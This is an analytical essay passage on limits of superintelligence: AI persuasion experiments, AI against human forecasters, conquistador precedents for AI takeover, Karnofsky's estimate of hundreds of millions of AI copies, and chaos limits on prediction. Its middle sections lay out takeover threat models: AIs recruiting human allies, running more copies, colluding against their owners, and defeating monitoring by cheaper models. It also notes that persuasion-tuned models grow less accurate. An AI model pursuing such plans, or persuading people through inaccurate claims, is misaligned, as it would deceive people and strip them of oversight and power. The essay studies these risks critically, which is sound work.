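The AI systems moved people by an average of 13 or 14 points, nearly three times as far as the random workers did and about 40 per cent further than the coached debaters. Even the best individual human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of only 9.9 points.

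In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. That left the AI ahead by 1.5 points. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

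### What the experiments leave standing

These results show that persuasion is not capped at the human level in typed conversations between strangers about policy. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is narrower, and the experiments barely test it, because nobody tried to talk participants into doing something seriously bad for them. Participants lose nothing by changing their opinion on a policy, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is an even smaller sacrifice than the £20 that Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed.

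The format also suited the AI. The canvassers had to type, although they normally work face to face, as those in Florida did. Broockman and Kalla's ten points give reason to doubt that the canvassers' 6.9 points are the best human canvassing can do, though they came from a different topic and country and aren't directly comparable with the AI's 13. The human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person replied. Narayanan and Kapoor allow their humans simple tools, and a debater with a file of ready-made arguments might have done better.

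When the researchers limited the AI to messages about as long as a debater's and made it wait about a minute and a half before replying, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. So the AI seems to have won by producing far more text, an advantage that a human-level mind would get from speed alone. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, but it mattered a lot in text-based persuasion.

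A lower bound can rest on what either a human or a machine has already done. Current AI systems can move opinion by about 13 points in these conditions, so a superintelligence with the same access could too. The bound depends on that access, though. The participants were volunteers paid about £12 an hour for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would give a stranger that much attention without pay.

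### Is AI persuasion levelling off?

A ceiling might exist somewhat above the best humans. One sign would be shrinking gains from further improvements to AI, and the number of factual claims an AI makes gives some evidence of this. Unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for constrained AI. Across all groups of human and AI persuaders, the effect on opinion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. Going from 12 to 37 claims added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, going from 37 to 74 claims would add another 2.6 points.

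But people can only read so fast. The AI was already sending about 1,900 words per conversation, in six or seven messages of 294 words. An adult reading at 240 words a minute needs eight minutes for that, more than half of a typical conversation. A superintelligence couldn't double the amount many more times without longer conversations, so it would have to persuade more with each claim.

Larger models don't obviously do that. In an earlier experiment, Hackenburg and other colleagues had 24 language models of different sizes each write single political messages. They found sharply diminishing returns to size, and the larger models' advantage seemed to come mostly from staying coherent and on topic. The 2026 experiments hint at something similar. AI moved opinion by about 13 points in both the first study and the third, which was run several months later and included newer models such as GPT-5.4.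 But several months is a short period, and the models had the same basic instructions each time, so a different strategy might change the result.

The models in the 2026 experiments had good instructions but were general-purpose systems, so training them specifically to persuade might still have improved them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more so. Both increased persuasiveness more than making a model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual did.

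In 2025, the methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made their claims less accurate. In 2026, the total number of claims predicted how much people changed their views better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. A system that kept to the truth might therefore have a lower limit on how persuasive it could be than one that didn't.

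### The best human forecasters

The human floor is easier to measure in forecasting, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Between 2011 and 2015, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran a team in a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community and called their most accurate volunteers superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

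The Brier score is a common measure of forecasting accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. As of October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on the ForecastBench test, and the language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 (*AI forecasting in 2026* compares the two).

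The Brier score lets us state Narayanan and Kapoor's claim exactly. Let q be the event's true probability given all the evidence that anyone could have gathered by then. The expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's own mistake. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, even a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and one who answers 60 per cent expects 0.22. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that trained humans have already made the second term very small. Nobody can check this directly because q is unobservable. But if another forecaster reliably scores better on the same questions, the humans' second term can't have been close to zero.

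Human forecasts probably contain some avoidable error, because people can't read everything. Robert de Neufville, a human forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, gives an example in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*. Preseen's AI forecasting agent worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single question. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week, and argues that people often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long.

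### AI against human teams in 2026

By July 2026, several AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test. On questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events, a system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. That estimate becomes less reliable over time.

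The AI win that got the most attention came on 5 September, when an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, open to both people and machines. Hindustan Times reports that AIs also came second and fifth, and The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* confirms that AIs took the top two places. A year earlier, a bot run by Metaculus had come 37th out of 551.

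A cup has hundreds of entrants and only about fifty questions, so the winner is usually lucky as well as good. De Neufville compares the results to exhibition matches. Three AIs finishing in the top five is better evidence than one win. It shows that AI now belongs among the best entrants, but not that it is more accurate than a team of the best people, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor asked for.

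Metaculus also runs a closer test of that comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the best AI bots answer the same questions. The bots can't see the professionals' answers, and Metaculus combines each side's forecasts into a team forecast. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in each season. Zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better.

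| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

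AI has passed the best humans at text-based persuasion by at least four points and has roughly caught up with them at forecasting. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, treats both of their predictions as false or soon to be false. That was premature for forecasting, because no AI has yet clearly beaten a team of professionals on the same questions.

AI has also caught up only on ordinary questions about whether something will happen. People making decisions often need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. AI did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it in about 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts at the institute thought in late 2026 that AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

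### How much room is left above the best forecasters

The bots' scores rose steeply and then came almost level with the humans'. This could be because both teams were close to the limit, so neither could get far ahead, or because the bots were still improving and happened to be level with people in 2026. Two close seasons are too few to tell which explanation is right. If the bots pulled clearly ahead over the next few seasons, the humans could not have been at the limit. The case for a ceiling near human accuracy would be much stronger if both teams stayed level for years while AI improved at everything else.

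Some room above both teams must exist already, provided they are equally accurate and don't always agree. Let a and b be their forecasts for an event, and let o be the outcome. Then

((a + b)/2 − o)² = [(a − o)² + (b − o)²]/2 − (a − b)²/4.

The left side is the Brier score of the average of the two forecasts. Unless the forecasts are identical, this score is lower than the mean of their separate scores, and lower is better. Suppose the professionals answer 60 per cent, the bots answer 80 per cent, and the event happens. The teams score 0.16 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.10, while the average forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09. If the teams are equally accurate over many questions, averaging their forecasts scores better than either team. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, for which the same conclusion holds.

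The professionals and the bots do disagree. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64 per cent of the 99 questions both teams answered, but the average scores were almost level because the bots often won by larger margins. If the two teams really are equally good, averaging their forecasts would beat both, so neither has reached the limit. This proves there is room for improvement, but perhaps not much. If their forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, averaging improves the Brier score by only 0.0025.

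Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a human who consults a bot is just a human with a tool. They write that AI isn't more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people acting with its help. But a human team allowed to use the best AI available could always copy the AI's answer, which would make the prediction that AI won't outperform the team almost impossible to refute. Their wording allows the team only "simple automated tools", which keeps the prediction testable.

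A single method that beats the best humans is enough to show that the ceiling isn't at the human level, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling. Both measures have built-in limits, since agreement with a proposal can't exceed 100 points out of 100 and a Brier score can't fall below zero. The real limits are probably tighter. Some people won't change their minds whatever anyone tells them, and some events depend on chaotic systems such as the weather, so q(1 − q) stays above zero for any forecaster. A superintelligence would face these limits too, but neither the persuasion experiments nor the forecasting tournaments show how far above the best humans the limits are.

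## Conquest by small groups, and the power of many human-level minds

A system might not need to be much better than people at persuasion, forecasting or anything else to overpower them. One argument for this is that small groups with modest advantages have sometimes conquered far larger societies. Another is that even if a machine thought no better than a skilled human, its owner could run many copies of it. Both arguments address what a system could do if it, or whoever controlled it, tried to take power, but not why either would try.

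### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses history to challenge the assumption that a group can take over the world only if it is stronger than everybody else combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he held Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec empire, which had several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire with 168 men. At Cajamarca he invited the emperor Atahualpa to a meeting, attacked his several thousand attendants and took him prisoner, without losing any Spanish soldiers. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European troops, seized ports around the Indian Ocean from states that also had gunpowder and sometimes had more cannons than he did.

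Kokotajlo doubts that weapons fully explain these conquests. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the missing factor was cunning gained from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, while the Incas had never faced anything similar. The conquerors also succeeded despite knowing little about the places they attacked and despite fighting one another. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI with an advantage of about that size might take over too, without exotic weapons or irresistible powers of persuasion. He said in the post that he was not a historian, but in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading history books had not changed his overall opinion.

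One objection to these examples is that they were picked because they succeeded. Kokotajlo answers that three successful conquerors from the same corner of Europe in one generation can't be a coincidence. He also says that the conquistadors had few failures, but they had quite a lot. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews a book about Pedro de Alvarado, who tried to take the northern Inca lands in 1534. Many of his people died in the snow of the Andes, and he arrived to find a rival Spaniard already there. Pánfilo de Narváez took some 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and only four are known to have survived. Even Afonso failed to capture Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea trade open to his competitors. The successful conquests show that a small force can conquer a large society, but not that it can do so reliably.

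### Allies and smallpox

Dyck calls it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires, because they had so much help. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, against between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. The two sides were roughly similar in size, and Spaniards made up about one per cent of the attackers. The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a long-standing enemy of the Mexica, who ruled the Aztec empire. According to Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. In Peru, Atahualpa had just defeated his half-brother in a war of succession when Pizarro arrived, and peoples the Incas had conquered joined the Spanish side.

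Disease helped too, though scholars disagree about how much. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with the Spanish army under Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to replace Cortés. *Emergence of epidemic diseases* treats it as the pivotal factor in the fall of Tenochtitlan. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) puts the deaths from this first epidemic at 5 to 8 million. The historian Francis Brooks thought the outbreak was mild, according to *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1994).

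The epidemic killed the new Mexica ruler, Cuitláhuac, at a critical moment, but it also killed many of Cortés's allies. Acuna-Soto and colleagues add that later epidemics, beginning in 1545 and 1576, killed another 7 to 17 million people. These later deaths came too late to explain the conquest, though they help explain how Spain kept control of Mexico.

In Peru, smallpox may have helped the Spanish before they began fighting. *Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples* (1993) describes its arrival ahead of Pizarro's troops as well documented. Many historians believe it killed the emperor Huayna Capac, whose death set off the war between his sons. *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) questions that story.

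Kokotajlo replies that disease helped mainly by causing chaos, and that Afonso succeeded without an epidemic. That's true, but Afonso was trying to hold ports that his ships could reach, so his success doesn't show that a small force could have conquered an inland empire whose people were healthy and united.

### What the Spanish advantage did

*Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003) gives the best account of how technology and alliances worked together. On open ground the Spaniards were almost unbeatable. Native archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spaniard could fire a gun, but their arrows seldom got through metal armour. In narrow places the Spaniards were vulnerable, and between 400 and 600 of them died when the Mexica drove them out of Tenochtitlan in 1520. Without allies they would eventually have starved or lost to greater numbers.

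Townsend argues that technology also kept the allies on Cortés's side. Cortés burned towns that resisted him, and their warriors couldn't stop his horsemen. Seven ships brought more men, horses and powder in mid-1520, and three more came in early 1521. After the Mexica captured forty Spaniards in one battle, many allies left. By Cortés's account, they came back once another ship had delivered powder and crossbows.

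Townsend is more sceptical of the evidence for Cortés's cunning. He claimed to have arrested the emperor Moctezuma within about a week of reaching the capital and to have ruled through him for months. But the story comes from his own letters to the king, who could legally annex only lands that surrendered willingly or were won in a just war. She thinks the arrest probably happened in April 1520, when the rival Spanish army landed and Cortés was desperate.

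It makes little sense to ask what percentage of the outcome the Spanish advantage explains, because the Spaniards and the Tlaxcalans needed each other. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Mexica for decades without destroying them, and the Spaniards could not hold the city with the few allies they had in 1520. The advantage does explain why the Spaniards, who were one per cent of the army, ended up ruling the country. It was also larger than Kokotajlo suggests, because it included ocean-going ships and an overseas economy that could fill them.

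The conquests show that a group can win without being stronger than everyone else combined, if it can gain allies and keep them. The advantage of surprise applies less well to AI, because people have been writing about hostile machines for decades, whereas Moctezuma's advisers searched their records and found almost nothing about the strangers. But an AI would have a source of reinforcements, as the Spanish did with their ships, since more computing power would let it run more copies of itself.

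### A training run's worth of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to count those copies in 2022. His Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* briefly repeats Bostrom's case that a superintelligence could out-plan and out-invent humanity. Karnofsky then drops the assumption of superintelligence and imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more.

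Developing such a system takes far more computing than running it. Once the training is over, its owner can use the same amount of computing to run copies:

copies for one year = operations used in training / (operations per second to run one copy × seconds in a year).

Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ a second for each copy. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so

10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million.

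That is over a thousand times Google's staff in 2022, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats that number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could look for cheaper ways to run themselves. In a 2023 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, he called this a "population explosion".

Both inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated the computing power needed for AI partly from the amount the brain seems to use. Karnofsky chose values that fit an early arrival, around 2036. His figure for the computing power needed to run the AI is about a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his training figure is about ten times what the report expected to be available by 2036. He says the central assumptions would give even more copies, but later.

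The number of copies is so large because the imagined machine learns very inefficiently. Training it takes as much computation as running it for 320 million years. A person becomes a skilled adult in about 30 years. If a machine could learn that efficiently, the computation used to train it would be enough to run only about 30 copies for a year.

### The figures in 2026

Calculations based on real language models give far fewer copies so far. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Running it takes roughly 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token (a word or part of one). If a copy working at human speed needs ten tokens a second, which is a guess, the compute used for training could run about 150,000 copies for a year. Each copy needs about a twelfth of the compute Karnofsky assumed, but the training run used about 26,000 times less compute than the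 one he assumed. These copies also could not do a skilled person's job.

Newer models take more computing to train, and their developers seldom publish the figures. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of fast copies of it, and he linked this to the size of computing clusters expected by about 2027. One million copies at ten times human speed, his lowest figure, would do the work of ten million people, and five million at a hundred times, his highest, would do the work of 500 million. Karnofsky's total is within this range, though Amodei gives no calculation.

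The number of copies can also grow quickly after training. At the 25-fold yearly growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated, 150,000 copies would become 320 million in less than two and a half years. Based on the estimates available by 2026, a population of that size looks plausible within a few years of the first human-level system, but perhaps not on its first day.

### Getting the copies to work together

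Three hundred million workers are powerful only if they can coordinate. When 64 copies of Claude rewrote Bun, they sometimes undid one another's work, and the members of a much larger group would have more ways to interfere with one another. Karnofsky says little about coordination beyond noting that AIs could email each other.

A better reply is that the copies only have to coordinate well enough to beat their opponents, who have the same problem. Cortés won despite having to fight a Spanish army in the middle of his campaign. Copies also have advantages over human organisations, since they start with identical training and could in principle share whatever any one of them learns. *AI risk, new executive summary* suggests that they could then be trained as different specialists, forming a "super-committee" with the equivalents of Edison, Plato and Napoleon.

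The copies' similarity also makes them vulnerable, because a trick that fools one will probably fool most of them, and developers can study a few to learn how the rest are likely to behave. Karnofsky simply assumes that the copies would want to work together against people. If only one in a thousand did, the group would number 320,000 instead of his 320 million.

### Power stations and chip factories

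People run the factories that make chips and the power stations that supply data centres. If a population of programs turned against them, people might switch off its servers. Even if the servers stayed on, the chips would wear out, and making new ones takes mines, chemical plants and thousands of specialised suppliers.

The Spaniards in Tenochtitlan were in a similar position, because they relied on the city for food. Townsend cites a resident who recalled that when people stopped feeding the Spaniards, their horses ate the straw mats off the floor. The Spaniards had to flee and recovered only because Tlaxcala took them in.

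Karnofsky thinks AIs could solve the problem in much the same way, by finding human allies who would own property and computers on their behalf. He also expects companies and governments to remove much of the dependence themselves. Using AI is profitable, so they may put it in charge of robots, vehicles and weapons before anyone sees a reason to worry. By then, switching it off could shut down much of the economy. This reply is persuasive for a world that has relied on AI for years, but much weaker for the first months after training, when the copies may have a lot of computing power and very few robots.

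Dependence on human workers would also protect people better against extermination than against losing power. A system whose goal was to kill everyone would first need machines to do their work. One whose goal was to rule could leave people at their jobs, much as Spain kept using native labour in Peru. Kokotajlo imagines a similar case, in which a human faction wins a conflict with help from AI advisers and the advisers end up in control.

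### Opponents with AI of their own

The first developer to train a human-level system might not have the only one for long. A rival that finished six months later could run a similar number of copies. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) points out that a superintelligence might face billions of humans and billions of capable AI agents, all with reasons to stop any single agent from taking over. Cheap models could also watch stronger ones for signs of plotting.

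Karnofsky answers that a balance of power helps only if the AIs stay loyal to their owners. If they share goals that conflict with ours and prefer to cooperate with each other, the defenders' AIs add to the attackers' numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that people won't know how to steer any of these systems well enough to rely on them. Kraus replies that steering them may be easier than that, and that even imperfect loyalty might be enough to prevent widespread collusion.

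Kraus seems right that the outcome depends on which side the other AIs take. Suppose there are a billion AI agents in the world and 320 million belong to the attacker. If all the others defend their owners, the attacker is outnumbered by more than two to one, but if half of them change sides, the attacker has almost two-thirds of the total. We can't infer which side they will take from the number of copies. The conquest of Mexico also depended on which side people joined, and Spain later broke its treaties with the Tlaxcalans who had joined Cortés.

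People would probably notice some warning signs. Karnofsky expects them too, but he compares the situation to a revolution, where people can go from grumbling to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning. Kraus thinks visible disruption would more likely alarm the public and lead governments to act before anyone built a superintelligence.

### Why human-level ability is enough

Karnofsky's argument can persuade people who doubt that minds can get much better than ours. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor were right that trained people are near the limit in forecasting, millions of human-level forecasters could study millions of questions at once. But Kelly's objection about breadth still applies, because each copy has to have as wide a range of abilities as a skilled remote worker.

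A superintelligence can match any one of these copies at the thinking involved, so what the copies could achieve is also a lower bound on what it could achieve, as long as it can do as much work in total. That depends on how much computing it needs. If each superintelligent mind needed a thousand times as much computing as a human-level one, the hardware that runs 320 million copies would run 320,000 superintelligent minds, which would have to make up the difference by thinking faster or better.

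The bound is much firmer for work than for conquest. Large groups of skilled people already write software, do research and run companies, so there are precedents for what a large population of human-level minds could do if the rest of the world cooperated, but none for hundreds of millions of people without bodies or territory defeating everybody else. Karnofsky's closest case is a thought experiment in which a huge population of skilled humans on another planet attacks us using only the internet. He is right that we should worry about them, but nobody knows whether they would win.

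## Tic-tac-toe, chess and weather, where limits can be proved

Nobody can list everything that 320 million hostile copies of a human-level mind might try, so nobody can prove an upper limit on what they could achieve. But in a few fields people can prove a limit, or come close, because the rules of a game restrict the moves or a law of physics applies to every strategy.

### Games with a known best result

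Tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, and there are 255,168 ways to play it. A computer can search them all in about a second, and the search shows that either player can always avoid losing. A superintelligence would therefore draw every game against a careful ten-year-old. This limit is exact, and many people have already reached it, but it only applies against an opponent who makes no mistakes. A player who is good at setting traps can still beat a careless opponent more often than a player who isn't.

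In 2007, after an 18-year project, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play in draughts (checkers) also leads to a draw. Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁴, and nobody has solved it. We know from the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work in 1913 that either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw, but we don't know which. Most experts expect a draw. Computers have worked out perfect play only for endings with seven or fewer pieces on the board.

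Chess programs overtook the best humans anyway. In the rating system that chess players use, a player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating, the record for a human, was 2882. The leading programs are at about 3,600, although they earn their ratings mostly by playing one another, so the gap of 700 is approximate. At that gap the human scores fewer than two points in a hundred games. The programs may still be some way from perfect play. A machine has to meet a much higher standard to be unbeatable than to beat every human, and only the lower one matters if its opponents are human.

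### When errors double

Weather forecasters know most of the relevant physics but can't measure the starting state exactly, and the atmosphere is chaotic. Suppose a forecast starts with an error e₀ that doubles every two days. After t days the error is

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/2).

A forecast that starts with error e₀ and is useful until the error reaches E lasts 2 × log₂(E/e₀) days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20, days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20. Once the calculation is right, further thought extends the forecast only if it leads to better measurements.

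The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that better instruments can't extend weather forecasts indefinitely, as they could in this example. Errors in the position of a storm double in about three days, but errors in a single cloud double sooner, and errors in the eddies inside the cloud sooner still. These small errors then spread to larger scales until they affect the storm.

Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, illustrates the consequence with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives useful forecasts for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model represent smaller features, but errors in those features grow twice as fast, so the improvement adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds half as much again. However many times the forecasters repeat this, the total never exceeds

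7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

This is a much stronger limit than steady doubling, because no improvement in measurement can overcome it. But nobody has proved that it holds. Palmer says it is unknown whether the equations of fluid motion strictly have this property, and he links the question to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI later claimed to have solved. Lorenz (1975) also pointed out that the theory guarantees that predictability is eventually lost but doesn't give the rate. The figure of about two weeks comes from simulations.

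Some of the most detailed estimates of this limit are by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* They put the useful range of forecasts at about ten days, up from seven some thirty years earlier. They ran the European weather centre's model ten times from each of six dates, using starting states that differed by only a tenth of the present uncertainty. After 15 days, forecasts that had begun almost identically on 24 December 2015 looked like random samples of winter weather. One had extreme cold over most of the United States, whereas the real cold struck northern Europe. They concluded that a tenfold reduction in the starting error would add at most five days. Two other meteorologists, Žagar and Szunyogh, disputed the methods, and *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) defends them.

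### A month of weather, in hindsight

Machine learning has produced the most direct challenge to the two-week limit. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast from past weather records. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran the forecast, compared it with the actual weather, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. With more precise arithmetic on 61 of the dates, the forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and kept detectable skill for 33.

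No forecaster could have made these adjustments at the time, because they relied on knowing the outcome. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting states exist, and leave open whether anyone can find them in advance. The adjusted states might have been closer to the real atmosphere than the original ones, or they might merely have cancelled out GraphCast's faults. To check, they ran the same states in another AI model, Pangu-Weather. At four days the error fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast, so part of the gain probably came from more accurate starting states, but much of it was specific to GraphCast. Adding the average adjustment to every starting state, which needs no knowledge of the particular day, reduced the error by only one or two per cent.

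AI weather models may also be unable to test Lorenz's limit at all, because the very fast early growth of tiny errors seen in physics-based models doesn't occur in them. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training data, which leave out small and fast-changing features of the weather. The models learn the average effect of those features without the errors that come with them. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version that steps forward one hour at a time, small errors grew in a way much closer to what Lorenz expected, and forecasts were useful for only two days.

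Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained models to run backwards, and one could reconstruct the weather of the previous six and a half days from a single day's data. That should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy information about earlier weather. An AI model's ability to follow the weather for a month may therefore reflect how the model works more than how predictable the atmosphere is.

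Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small eddies may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns, in which case the models lose little by leaving them out. A real forecast that stayed accurate for a month would be good evidence for this. Until somebody makes one, about two weeks is still the best estimate of the limit for day-to-day weather, though it has a weaker basis than the result for tic-tac-toe.

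An earlier limit on weather forecasting turned out to apply to only one method. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, one estimate was that forecasting from past records alone would take 10³⁰ years of data. The estimate assumed that forecasters would search the records for a day that resembled today and see what followed. AI models use a different method and forecast with about 40 years of data.

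### Pinball and the human brain

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has argued that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) imagine a mind with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. It might have little room to outdo us at tasks so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that nobody can do them well. They argue that predicting a chaotic system for long is too hard in this way.

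Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gaps L between them are 5 centimetres wide. Because the disks are curved, two balls on slightly different paths leave at different angles. Each bounce multiplies the distance between the paths by at least 2L/R, which is 5 here. If the uncertainty starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces it is

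5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres ≈ 2.4 centimetres,

which is more than the radius of a disk. Nobody can then tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. A camera accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre would lose track after about five bounces, so atomic precision gains only seven more.

A pinball is heavy enough that the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics allows its starting position to be set much more precisely than an atom's width, which Heninger thinks is the best the principle allows. LIGO, an American observatory, detects movements much smaller than a proton in mirrors that weigh 40 kilograms. If the principle were the only obstacle, an observer could in theory locate an 80-gram ball about ten million times more precisely than Heninger assumes. This correction raises the limit only from 12 bounces to about 22.

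Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Forecasters know roughly how many rainy days there will be next July, though not which days they will be. Heninger and Johnson add that in some systems even such averages drift unpredictably, and they suspect that the human brain has some of this chaos. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, though they can also behave regularly. If the chaos affects what people do, a superintelligence would find it harder to predict and manipulate them. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) argues that some long-term human behaviour is unpredictable, but not all of it, since we plainly can predict some.

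The weaker claim is plausible, but manipulation seldom requires exact prediction. The AI systems that moved people's opinions by 13 points on average didn't need to forecast anyone's neural activity. Chaos may matter more for how long an influence lasts. One reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggested that if a manipulator had to keep correcting a person's drifting thoughts, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to undo the influence. Most of the opinion change in the AI experiments faded within months, though ordinary forgetting could explain that.

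### Steering without predicting far ahead

The argument that chaos limits achievement assumes that achievement requires prediction. AI Impacts holds that this is true of many tasks, in which a highly skilled agent must be able to predict what will follow from each of its choices. Heninger himself mentions an exception in pinball, where professionals catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the table. Readers who discussed *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong thought this example conceded the argument, and one reported that professionals can keep playing for days without losing a ball.

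Their main objection is that controlling a system can be much easier than predicting it. Suppose a machine could see the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce. The error would grow to half a millimetre by the next disk, where the machine would measure and correct it again. Because the error would never get larger than that, the machine could guide the ball through a thousand bounces as easily as ten. Without the nudges, the same machine could predict only three or four bounces ahead. Fusion researchers already do something similar with tokamaks, which use magnetic fields to hold a very hot, unstable gas in place. Fast electronics adjust the fields before disturbances can grow.

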